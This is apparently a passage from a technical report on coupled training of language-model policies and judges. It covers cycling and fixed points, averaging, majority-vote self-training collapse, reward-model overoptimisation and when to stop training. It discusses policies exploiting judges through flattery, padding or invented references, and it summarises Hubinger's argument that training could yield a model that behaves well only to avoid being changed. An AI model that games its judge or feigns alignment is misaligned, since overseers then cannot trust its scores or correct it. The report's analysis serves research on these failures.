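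Even when training cycles, we can predict without following its path that it will end with flattery between −1 and 1, wherever it starts. The cycle is harmless if every policy in that range is acceptable, but if only half of the range is acceptable, we need to know where in the cycle training will stop.

Neural networks further complicate the analysis because training adjusts weights, while the game depends on behaviour. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras study this in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), using what they call hidden bilinear games. A smooth function turns each player's parameters into a strategy, and the strategies then play a simple zero-sum game. For example, a policy with weights θ might flatter with probability f(θ), while a judge with weights φ checks for flattery with probability g(φ).

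Flokas and colleagues prove that when each player has two options and the only equilibrium has both randomizing, gradient learning in continuous time follows a closed orbit. This holds from any start where both players can reach their equilibrium probabilities and neither is at a flat spot of the function that turns its parameters into probabilities. A quantity like energy stays constant along the orbit, so the players can't reach the equilibrium unless they start there. With more options, the motion can be more complicated, but under further assumptions about how the parameters divide among the options, almost every state still returns arbitrarily close to itself, a property called Poincaré recurrence. If the functions are sigmoids and the players update simultaneously in discrete steps, the energy never decreases, so training can't converge to the equilibrium either.

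From other starting weights, training settles, but not at the equilibrium that the analysis predicts. Suppose the equilibrium requires the policy to flatter half of the time, but from its starting weights the policy can't get past a local maximum of f at 0.3. Flokas and colleagues prove that, for some choices of f and g, a set of starting weights with positive measure leads to fixed points like this one, which are not equilibria of the underlying game.

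The theorems cover zero-sum games without anchors, and the results about orbits and recurrence also assume exact gradients. The theorems are a reason not to assume convergence, but they don't prove that a particular policy and judge will cycle. Flokas and colleagues leave open whether methods such as extragradient would help in their games, and they observe that the positive results for simple games don't extend to complicated ones.

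*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled training rule guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled here if it depends only on the current strategies and each player's own payoffs. A policy and judge in coupled training can be uncoupled in this sense, because neither has to use the other's payoffs.

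*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some games no continuous, deterministic rule leads from every start to a Nash equilibrium, even if the rule can use everyone's payoffs. These games are degenerate, meaning that they depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. For approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance, however, the impossibility covers a set of games with positive measure. Neither theorem rules out convergence in a given game, and neither applies to rules with memory or randomness. But a developer who relies on convergence has to argue for it from the features of the particular game.

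### Why averages can settle when the last state doesn't

Over a full lap of the circle, flattery averages zero. The equations explain why. With simultaneous steps, y changes by sx each time, so the average of x over T steps is exactly

(final y − initial y) / (sT).

If y stays bounded, the average of x must approach zero as T grows, even though x never settles. In the toy game with simultaneous steps, y isn't bounded, and the average flattery after 1,000 steps is about −1.1. Probabilities, however, are bounded between 0 and 1.

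A more general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. If both players' regret is at most ε per round after many rounds of a zero-sum game, then neither player could have averaged more than ε above their actual earnings by playing a fixed strategy against the opponent's average strategy. Adding the two bounds shows that the amounts the players could gain by switching away from their average strategies total at most 2ε. So if regret per round goes to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on the order of play, so it holds even if the strategies cycle the whole time.

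Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that players' average strategies can converge to equilibrium while their current strategies move away from it. They study games such as matching pennies, where two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half of the time. Under gradient learning with a fixed step size, play spirals outward, and after a finite number of steps, at least one player at every step is choosing one side with certainty. An opponent who knew which side could win every time. But total regret grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks and the average strategies converge to even odds.

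To use this guarantee, a developer would have to keep checkpoints from the whole run and pick one at random for each request. This mixture may still not be what we want, because if half of the checkpoints flatter too much and half are too harsh, their average can match the equilibrium even though no single answer does.

Averaging the weights uses far fewer resources, but it loses the guarantee. The regret argument requires the payoff against an average strategy to equal the average of the payoffs, and a network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights. Suppose a policy flatters with probability equal to the sigmoid of θ, and θ is 0 for half of training and 4 for the other half. The average probability of flattery is about 74%, but a policy with the average weight, 2, flatters about 88% of the time. The mismatch can be worse with two weights. If a network multiplies its input by ab, then a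 = b = 1 and a = b = −1 give identical behaviour, but averaging these weights gives a network that always outputs zero.

Flokas and colleagues state that their positive result about averages concerns a distribution over parameters. They prove that the time averages of f and g converge to their equilibrium values, not that the averages of θ and φ do. They also cite work in which time-averaging helped a wide range of GANs in practice. Averaging weights can plausibly help when the weights are close together, since a network's behaviour is then nearly linear in them, but weights from a large cycle may be too far apart for this to hold. A developer could instead approximate the mixture of checkpoints by training a new network to imitate outputs sampled from all of them, though the approximation would only be as good as the imitation.

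### What happened when people trained networks

The first evidence about real networks came from GANs. Mescheder and colleagues showed that in their one-parameter GAN, neither simultaneous nor alternating gradient steps converge without regularization. Penalizing the discriminator's slope on real data, which in this model anchors only the judge, made training converge locally. The same penalty worked well when they trained large image generators.

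Berard and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined the regions where GAN training ended up. They found signs of rotation there, and the generator was often at a saddle point of its own loss. Some small change would still have lowered that loss, so the pair wasn't at a local Nash equilibrium. The GANs nevertheless produced good images. Whether training settles, whether it reaches an equilibrium and whether it produces a useful model are therefore separate questions. People can judge a GAN's usefulness independently by looking at its images, but developers often lack an independent check on a policy trained to score well with a judge.

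For language models, the clearest result about the last iterate concerns policies that compete with each other. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a fixed preference model gives each answer's probability of winning. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. The paper's small test has three possible answers: b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. No answer is best, and the equilibrium policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

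Three existing algorithms, iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO, cycled in this game and moved away from the equilibrium. A fourth, INPO, uses a fixed anchor and converged to the wrong point. COMAL is designed to avoid both problems by solving the game with an anchor, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. In the toy game, solving with anchors of strength k on both players multiplies the distance from the original fixed point by k/√(1 + k²), which is about 0.71 for k = 1. Because the anchor moves every round, the error keeps shrinking.

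Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last iterate converges to an exact equilibrium, even when each round is solved only approximately. The proof treats a policy as a table of probabilities and makes the strong assumption that some equilibrium gives probability to every answer the initial policy could give. If one of two answers beats the other 75% of the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case. The assumption is also hard to meet for a language model, which gives some probability to almost any string of words, including nonsense that should have none in equilibrium.

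They also trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, for 18 iterations. Against policies from the other algorithms, COMAL's final policies won at least 60.2% of comparisons on Llama and 56.8% on Qwen. With weak anchors, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated quickly on Llama after the sixth iteration. Stronger anchors made them steadier but limited how good they became. Qwen stayed stable with weak anchors, so an algorithm's stability can depend on the model. COMAL used a much stronger anchor on Llama after the first six iterations, and it changed its reference only every six iterations.

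These runs show that COMAL is useful, but win rates against existing policies don't measure exploitability. The preference model was also fixed throughout, so the runs don't test what happens when the judge learns too.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a judge against a generator that tries to change correct steps in mathematical solutions into wrong ones. The generator gains a point if the judge accepts a wrong step, gets nothing if the judge catches it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The judge gains a point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. Both are 8-billion-parameter models, and they take turns training for five gradient steps each. Both use KL anchors, a bonus for varied outputs, and optimistic updates.

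To test the judge, Juneja and colleagues used it to guide a separate model through mathematics problems. With the full method, that model averaged 85.2% accuracy across three benchmarks. Its average was 79.2% without optimistic updates, 80.9% without the variety bonus, and 78.4% without either. So the techniques that damp the motion in the toy game also led to a better judge. But the experiment measures only the judge's usefulness, so we can't tell from it whether the worse judges came from pairs that were cycling.

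Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof that their method converges quickly to a unique equilibrium. They conclude that the game is strongly monotone, which guarantees convergence, because each player's regularized payoff is strictly concave in its own strategy. That inference isn't valid in general-sum games. The shared cost u²/2 + 2uv + v²/2, from the discussion of fixed points, is strictly convex for each player separately, yet gradient steps lead away from its equilibrium. The argument would hold if the anchors were strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players. Juneja and colleagues say that they don't claim to find the equilibrium, and that large-scale training dynamics need further study.

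### Training against past opponents

In that project, half of the judge's training data are correct steps and half are errors from current and past versions of the generator. Juneja and colleagues replay past errors so that the judge doesn't forget how to catch them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, likewise trained against a league of earlier versions of its players.

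In the toy game, replay makes the players move away from the fixed point faster. If each player responds equally to the opponent's current and previous values, with s = 0.1, the distance from the fixed point grows by about 1% per step instead of 0.5%. Each player is reacting to old information, which is the opposite of the optimistic method's extrapolation.

Replay helps when the judge can defend against several exploits at once. Suppose a policy can flatter, pad its answers or invent references. A judge trained only on the policy's current outputs might learn to catch flattery, then forget how while learning to catch padding, and the policy could exploit each weakness in turn. If the judge keeps seeing old exploits, it can learn to reject all three, which ends the cycle. In the toy game, however, the judge can adjust only one number, which it can't raise and lower at the same time. So whether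 replay stops a real cycle depends on whether the old and new lessons conflict. The ablation by Juneja and colleagues covers optimistic updates and the variety bonus, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

A frozen judge removes one source of cycling, but two debaters can still destabilize each other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a Gemini model as both a generator, which solves mathematics problems, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker Gemini model decides which role wins. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep the two roles stable. In the toy game, such a cut reduces the outward drift per lap by roughly the same factor.

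The critic caused a more serious failure in early runs. Its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words on critiques fixed this. The generator's accuracy then peaked at about 74.7% and stayed near that level through many further steps. When the generator trained against the judge without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. This suggests that a balanced game can hold a useful property such as accuracy steady, although the debaters themselves may still have been changing.

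A constant win rate wouldn't prove that training has settled either, since both players could be improving together or cycling. To distinguish these two cases, developers can save checkpoints of the policy and judge throughout training and have every saved judge score the outputs of every saved policy. Later judges should keep catching the exploits that earlier ones learned to catch if the judge is steadily improving, but old exploits should start to work again if the pair is cycling. In the toy game with simultaneous steps, the judge from around step 16 penalizes flattery most heavily, and the judge from around step 47 is the most lenient. That later judge would give the flattering policy from step 0 a higher score than the policy's original judge did.

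## Which fixed point training reaches

If a system has several stable fixed points, a forecaster who wants to predict which one training reaches needs to know which basin of attraction training starts in and whether randomness can move it into another.

Self-consistency training is a useful case because the judge has no weights of its own. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy samples a group of answers to each question in a set with no answer key. The most common answer serves as the label. Samples that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The policy and judge are fully coupled because every update to the policy also changes the votes that determine its next rewards. For a single question, the state of training is just the probability of each answer, so the fixed points and basins are simple enough to calculate.

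### Two answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the policy gives the correct one with probability p. It samples three answers per step. If all three agree, they get equal scores and nothing changes. If two agree, the update favours their answer. The chance of exactly two correct samples is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of exactly two wrong ones is 3p(1 − p)². The difference is

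3p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

so on average p rises if it is above one half and falls if it is below. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1, of which only 0 and 1 are stable. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, prove the same result for every odd group size from three up.

A policy that starts at 60% correct therefore ends up always right, and one that starts at 40% ends up always wrong. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" leaves the equations unchanged, so we can't predict the outcome from the fixed points alone.

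Larger groups don't fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the majority answer among the samples from the policy's most likely answer. With more samples, the two are more likely to match, which helps only if the policy's most likely answer is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.4, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three samples and 21% with fifteen.

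With more than two answers, the leading answer needs only a plurality to win the vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that under this reward, the probability of the policy's most likely response converges to 1. But in practice each update uses one small group of samples, so a few lucky votes early on could put another answer ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training as a race that an answer wins when its probability first reaches 95%. Among the questions that the researchers kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 had a winner, and no other answer overtook it. By then, the policy rarely samples other answers, so they have almost no chance of winning a vote. If the winner is wrong, the correct answer can disappear from the samples, a failure that *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*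 (2026) names in its title.

### Three regimes

Developers can try to prevent this collapse with exploration, which here means any term that keeps the policy's probability spread over many answers. They usually choose its strength by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong it has to be.

The version they solve exactly uses a slightly different reward, which is the probability that another sample would agree. An answer with probability pᵢ therefore earns pᵢ. The exploration term is an anchor that pulls the policy toward giving all n answers equally often, and the coefficient c sets its strength. The policy computes its probabilities from one number per answer, called a logit, and raising an answer's logit makes it more probable relative to the others. The logit of answer i changes at the rate

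pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, or the chance that two samples agree. The first term raises answers that earn more than the average reward, and the second pulls every answer toward 1/n.

Now suppose that one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Subtracting a trailing answer's rate from the leader's shows that the lead grows when

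c < n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

and shrinks when c is larger. The right-hand side is small when no answer has much of a lead, because samples then rarely agree. It is largest when the leader has half of the probability, and it falls again near certainty, when few samples are left to convert.

For ten answers, the table gives the value that c has to exceed to stop the leader from taking over.

| Leader's probability at the start | Exploration needed |
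|---|---|
| just above 10% | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.178 |
| 30% | 0.233 |
| 40% | 0.267 |
| 50% or more | 0.278 |

The last row covers every higher starting point because a weaker pull can reduce a large lead without eliminating it. At c = 0.25, a leader that starts at 90% falls only to about 66%.

This gives three regimes. Below c = 0.1, the only stable fixed points are the ten collapsed policies, one for each answer. The anchor keeps the leading answer from taking all of the probability, but at c = 0.05 that answer still has about 95%. Above c = 0.278, the only stable fixed point is the uniform policy, which gives each answer 10% of the time. Between these values, all eleven fixed points are stable.

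At c = 0.2, for example, the dividing line is at 23.5%. A policy that starts with 30% on its leading answer collapses, and that answer ends up at 76.5%, while a policy that starts with 20% becomes uniform, even with the same question, reward and anchor.

The history of c matters for the same reason. Suppose a developer notices that a policy has collapsed at c = 0.2 and raises c to 0.3. The policy then becomes uniform, and it stays uniform if the developer lowers c to 0.2 again. The settings are the same as before, but the policy is at a different fixed point.

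Training doesn't cycle in this model because it always increases a single function of the policy. Hwang and Hwang prove that when c is below 0.1, almost every starting policy leads to the collapsed policy whose leading answer was the most probable one at the start. They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their order of probability. Such exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but a wrong answer that starts out more probable than the correct one stays more probable throughout training, whatever the value of c.

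### Why the learning rate drops out, and when it doesn't

At a fixed point, the effects of the reward and exploration on the policy cancel. Doubling the learning rate doubles both effects, so they still cancel at the same policy. Optimizers such as Adam, which scale the update separately for each weight, also leave the fixed points unchanged if the network can adjust every logit independently. These results assume exact gradients. Large or noisy steps can carry training across the boundary between regions that lead to different fixed points, so the learning rate can still affect which one training reaches.

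Sampling temperature, which developers raise to get more varied answers, also affects only how fast training reaches a fixed point in this model. In one of Hwang and Hwang's simulations without exploration, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made the policy collapse in 100 steps instead of 950.

The boundaries do move with the learning rate if it scales the reward term but not the exploration term. Suppose that after each update, developers blend a fixed fraction of a smoothed copy of the policy into the policy. Halving the learning rate then halves the reward's effect on each update but leaves the blending unchanged, so exploration becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. The boundaries therefore depend on the ratio of the blending fraction to the learning rate.

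A more common case arises in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If developers add an exploration term after this division, its strength relative to the reward depends on how spread out the rewards are, which changes as the policy changes. The usual KL penalty is also added after the division.

Hwang and Hwang calculated the boundaries for ten answers and groups of 16 samples, under both the agreement reward and TTRL's majority reward. As before, the policy is either uniform or has one leading answer.

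| Reward | What GRPO divides | Uniform policy stable above | Collapsed policies stable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | nothing | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Agreement | reward and exploration | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| Agreement | reward only | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Majority | nothing | 0.363 | 0.766 |
| Majority | reward and exploration | 0.348 | 0.737 |
| Majority | reward only | 0.806 | 1.587 |

The values in the first row are slightly below the exact values of 0.1 and 0.278 because the groups are finite. Dividing both terms changes the boundaries by 4% to 21%, but dividing only the reward at least doubles them, and multiplies them by 6 to 13 for the agreement reward. Under the agreement reward, a coefficient of 0.5 would prevent any collapse if neither term were divided, but would make collapse certain for any policy with one clear leader if only the reward were divided.

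The effect of an exploration bonus for rare answers also depends on whether it is added before or after rewards are normalized, which means subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight samples give the leading answer and earn a reward of 1, while the eighth gives a different answer and earns 0. Each sample's bonus is c times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group, so the odd sample gets c log 8 and the others get c log(8/7). If the bonus is added before normalization, the odd sample scores higher when c log 7 is above 1, which means c above 0.514. Normalizing the total doesn't change which score is higher. If the bonus is added afterward, the odd sample starts at −√7, or about −2.6, and the others start at 1/√7, or about 0.4, so the threshold rises to 1.554.

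### Tests with real models

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions in three settings. The simplest was a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions. When exploration was part of the loss, the exploration strength needed to prevent collapse varied by at most a factor of 1.09 across learning rates up to ten times apart. When they applied the same smoothing as a separate step, this threshold followed the predicted ratio to within 7%. The theory also predicts that, with ordered actions, dividing only the reward can remove the middle regime. In four runs with different seeds, policies that started spread out and policies that started collapsed ended up nearly the same at every value of c, as predicted.

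The next test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Training started from a collapsed policy, and c rose slowly under the agreement reward. In all four seeds, the policy escaped collapse within one evaluation of the predicted value, c = 0.243. Under the majority reward, dividing only the reward multiplied the escape point by 1.89 to 2.13, close to the predicted 2.07.

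The theory was worse at predicting which answer would win. It treats each question separately, but the questions share the model's weights, and most of them collapsed onto the same letter. Some collapsed questions even switched their leading letter, which can't happen in the theory. When c stayed fixed during a run, policies also escaped collapse at lower values of c than predicted, and Hwang and Hwang suggest that the shared weights may explain this too.

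The third test was closest to ordinary TTRL. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 competition problems, with eight samples per problem at each step. Hwang and Hwang used the answer key to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without exploration, 66% to 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed, depending on the seed. With a rare-answer bonus of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% had collapsed in any of six seeds. With the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% had collapsed in five seeds.

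In experiments that varied the bonus, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus came before the division, close to the predicted 0.514. When the bonus came after the division, the threshold fell between 1.2 and 1.8, and the prediction for a policy that had not yet collapsed was 1.375. The theory was less accurate about where the policy would settle. With a bonus of 0.6, it predicted that the leading answer would hold 71% to 88% of the probability, but the measured share was 56% to 67%.

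Preventing collapse had a drawback. The table compares the untrained model with the policies after training. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. In the last column, a separate reward model picks the best of 32 solutions.

| Policy | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| TTRL without bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
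| TTRL with bonus of 0.6 | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

Collapse raises pass@1 on problems where the correct answer was already the most common, because the policy stops giving other answers. With the bonus, the policy loses most of this gain but can still give correct answers on the other problems. A developer with a good way to choose among samples might want that tradeoff, but in this experiment the untrained model did best when the reward model chose.

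### Two models that judge each other

A wrong majority can be corrected only with information that the policy's own votes don't contain. In Co-RL, a system by Yang and colleagues, that information comes from a second model that shares no weights with the first. Both models answer each question, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer.

Suppose again that a question has two possible answers, and that the two models answer it correctly with probabilities p and q. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the models learn at the same rate, both end up always right when p + q is above 1 and always wrong when it is below 1. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for example, the first model's votes pull the second toward the right answer, while the second's votes pull the first toward the wrong one. The second model's probability starts closer to one half, so it crosses one half first, and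 after that both models improve. If they had trained separately, the first would have ended up right and the second wrong.

This enlarges the basin in which both models end up right, which Yang and colleagues emphasize, but also the basin in which both end up wrong. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, separate training would make the first model always right, while Co-RL makes both always wrong. If every combination of p and q were equally likely, Co-RL would raise the chance that both end up right from a quarter to a half, but it would raise the chance that both end up wrong by the same amount, so average accuracy would not change. Co-RL has an advantage when the model that is right tends to be further from one half than the model that is wrong.

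Accuracy improved when Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models from different families on unlabeled mathematics problems and gave one model in each pair rephrased versions of the questions. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Co-RL | Trained with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
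| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL uses two models, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with using TTRL to train each model in a pair separately. When each pair voted together on three mathematics benchmarks, the Co-RL pairs scored 66.9% and 72.3%, and the TTRL pairs scored 64.9% and 69.7%.

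The theory predicts that the two models will eventually agree on everything, but they were still far from that when training stopped. On average across the four models, pairs from different families that used rephrased questions agreed on about 60% of questions, compared with about 80% for pairs from the same family. Runs with less agreement also tended to gain more over TTRL. Yang and colleagues therefore measured these gains in models that had not reached the predicted fixed point, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate the models would be if they did.

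TTRL's accuracy also fell sharply late in training on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the end, Co-RL led by about 22 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The gaps in the benchmark scores behind the table are only 2 and 5 points on the same problems, so those scores presumably come from earlier checkpoints. The accuracy of TTRL's majority labels fell too. The theory that treats questions separately doesn't predict this, because under it each question should keep the majority answer it started with, right or wrong. The most likely explanation is again that the model uses the same weights for every question, so learning a wrong answer to one can change its answers to others.

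### When only the seed changes

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished between high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns early. If it is low, similar runs all converge to essentially the same solution. Hubinger didn't know which was closer to the truth, so he argued separately for each case that training could produce a model that behaves well only to avoid being changed.

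The self-consistency results suggest that, within one training method, a coefficient can determine whether the outcome depends on where training starts. In the small network and the multiple-choice test, Hwang and Hwang report that nearly every run outside the middle regime behaved as the theory predicted. Policies that started spread out always collapsed when the coefficient was below the lower boundary, and no policy stayed collapsed when it was above the upper one. The exceptions were one setting in which even a healthy policy met their definition of collapse and some runs whose steps became unstable. The pattern held in 132 further runs with new seeds. Inside the middle regime, the outcome depended on the starting policy, the seed, the learning rate and the optimizer.

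A seed can also matter when the judge is fixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

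These runs show that models can look the same on familiar tests and still differ in a property that the training data didn't determine. The runs had no coupling, so they aren't evidence about cycles or judges. But if honesty is such a property in a coupled system, similar reward curves across seeds would be weak evidence that the policies are equally honest.

### What the starting state adds

In self-consistency training, the fixed points and their stability predicted whether policies would collapse and roughly how much probability the leading answer would hold. But they couldn't predict which answer would lead, or whether it would be correct, because the equations treat all answers alike. In the middle regime, even predicting whether a policy would collapse required information about where training started.

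This information is much easier to get than a prediction of the whole trajectory. A developer can sample the untrained policy many times on each question and see which answer leads. This works well when the lead is large, but it takes many more samples when the policy is near a dividing line. With 32 samples, an estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to tell reliably which side of the 23.5% line the policy is on. About 500 samples would reduce the error to 2 points.

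Such a forecast would have been close on the competition problems. The most common answer was initially right on half of them, so pass@1 would end at 50% if every problem collapsed onto that answer. The policies trained without a bonus reached 48.1%. The match is partly luck, since a fifth to a third of the counted problems had not collapsed when training stopped. The forecast would also have missed the late drop in accuracy that Yang and colleagues saw with TTRL. Predicting that drop would require knowing how training on one question changes the policy's answers to the others, which can't be learned by sampling the untrained policy.

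## Stopping training before it settles

Developers usually decide in advance how many steps a training run will last, and they ship the resulting model. Even a correct forecast of the fixed point can therefore be wrong about the shipped model, which may be much better. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against a frozen judge. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.6% before training to about 58%. Around step 120 it fell below 52%, just as the judge's scores jumped to nearly the maximum of 1, and its reported final accuracy was 29.7%. A policy trained with a judge that kept learning finished at 58.05%. So a developer who stopped the frozen-judge run just before step 120 would have had a policy about as good as the one from coupled training.

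### The overoptimisation curve

The standard description of this rise and fall comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled data for training a smaller judge, which then stayed frozen while policies trained against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger than the judge in order to reproduce a problem with human preferences, which are too complex for a judge of limited size to capture.

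For policies trained with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, measured from the initial policy's level, roughly follows

d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the judge. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1).

The peak in true reward is the best place to stop. Beyond it the true reward falls, and when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, the policy is no better than it was at the start. Since d is the square root of the KL distance, the KL distance there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

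The formula also gives the gain lost by missing the peak. Stopping at t times the best distance yields t(1 − log t) of the largest possible gain, whatever a and b are. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the gain, while stopping at twice the best distance keeps 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop on the early side.

A developer could find the peak in advance by measuring the true reward twice early in the run and solving for a and b. Suppose that a = 3 and b = 1, which puts the peak at d = 7.4. Exact measurements of 4.6 at d = 2 and 6.5 at d = 4 would give the right peak. But if the second measurement is 10% too high, the predicted peak moves to d = 14.9, and a developer who stops there loses about 40% of the gain. These measurements have to come from people or another independent check, because the frozen judge's scores usually keep rising after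 the true reward starts to fall.

Without an anchor, a policy trained against a frozen judge settles only when it produces nothing but the responses the judge scores highest. Equilibrium analysis can identify that state correctly, but the developer wants to know about a state much earlier in training. The overoptimisation curve forecasts the path, but it tracks a single distance instead of billions of weights. To use it, a developer still has to find out how many training steps it takes to cover that distance.

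### Retraining the judge between rounds

The curve describes a judge that never changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the effect of retraining the judge on the policy's latest outputs. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new judge, with about 70 or 160 million parameters, on these comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

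In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round under every design. For most designs, the gains in true reward faded after three rounds. The loop may have been approaching a fixed point, or the small policy may have had little left to learn, and four rounds are too few to tell which.

Judges did best when they trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Restarting the policy from its original weights in every round was robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though their later judges were better. For these policies, the stopping point in round one affected the result in round four.

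These runs also show how little an anchor can tell us about the shipped model. With a KL penalty of strength λ toward the initial model, ref, the anchored resting policy from earlier becomes

p(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. At the resting point, scoring just 0.001 higher than another response would multiply a response's relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A policy there would produce almost nothing except the responses the judge scores highest. The penalty was too weak to prevent this, so the limit of 6,000 steps was probably the main thing that kept the policies from reaching that point.

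### Five recorded runs

Five projects from 2025 and 2026 show how long coupled training lasts in practice and why it ends. Four appeared earlier in this report: Cooper (Hong and colleagues), Tango (*RL Tango*), Mutual-Taught (Shi and colleagues) and URPO (Lu and colleagues). The fifth is RACE, from *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In RACE, a single model writes both the answers and the rubrics for grading them, and a frozen judge applies the rubrics.

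| System | Model sizes (parameters) | Length of training | How the stopping point was chosen | Had the curves flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 1 or 1.5 billion (policy), 1.5 billion (judge) | about 195 steps | fixed budget of 10 passes through the data | judge's accuracy yes, policy's accuracy not clearly |
| Tango | 7 billion each | 200 or 300 policy steps | fixed number of steps | no clear sign; the longer run scored higher |
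| Mutual-Taught | 8 billion each | two policy updates of roughly 150 steps each | data split, with checkpoints chosen by the judge | no |
| URPO | 7 or 8 billion (one model) | 100 warm-up steps, then joint training | main text gives no rule or total | main text gives no curves |
| RACE | 8 billion (answers and rubrics), 1.7 billion (frozen judge) | 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates | fixed number of policy updates | no |

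In Cooper, the judge's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point. The judge learned from reliable data. A rule-based checker picked out correct solutions, another model turned them into wrong ones, and the judge was trained to score the correct version higher. The policy's average training reward stayed near 0.5 with the updated judge but rose to nearly 1 with the frozen one. Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the judge removed exploits before the policy could build on them. The co-trained run continued for only about 75 steps after the frozen-judge run failed, so it might still have failed later, though the reliable data make that less likely.

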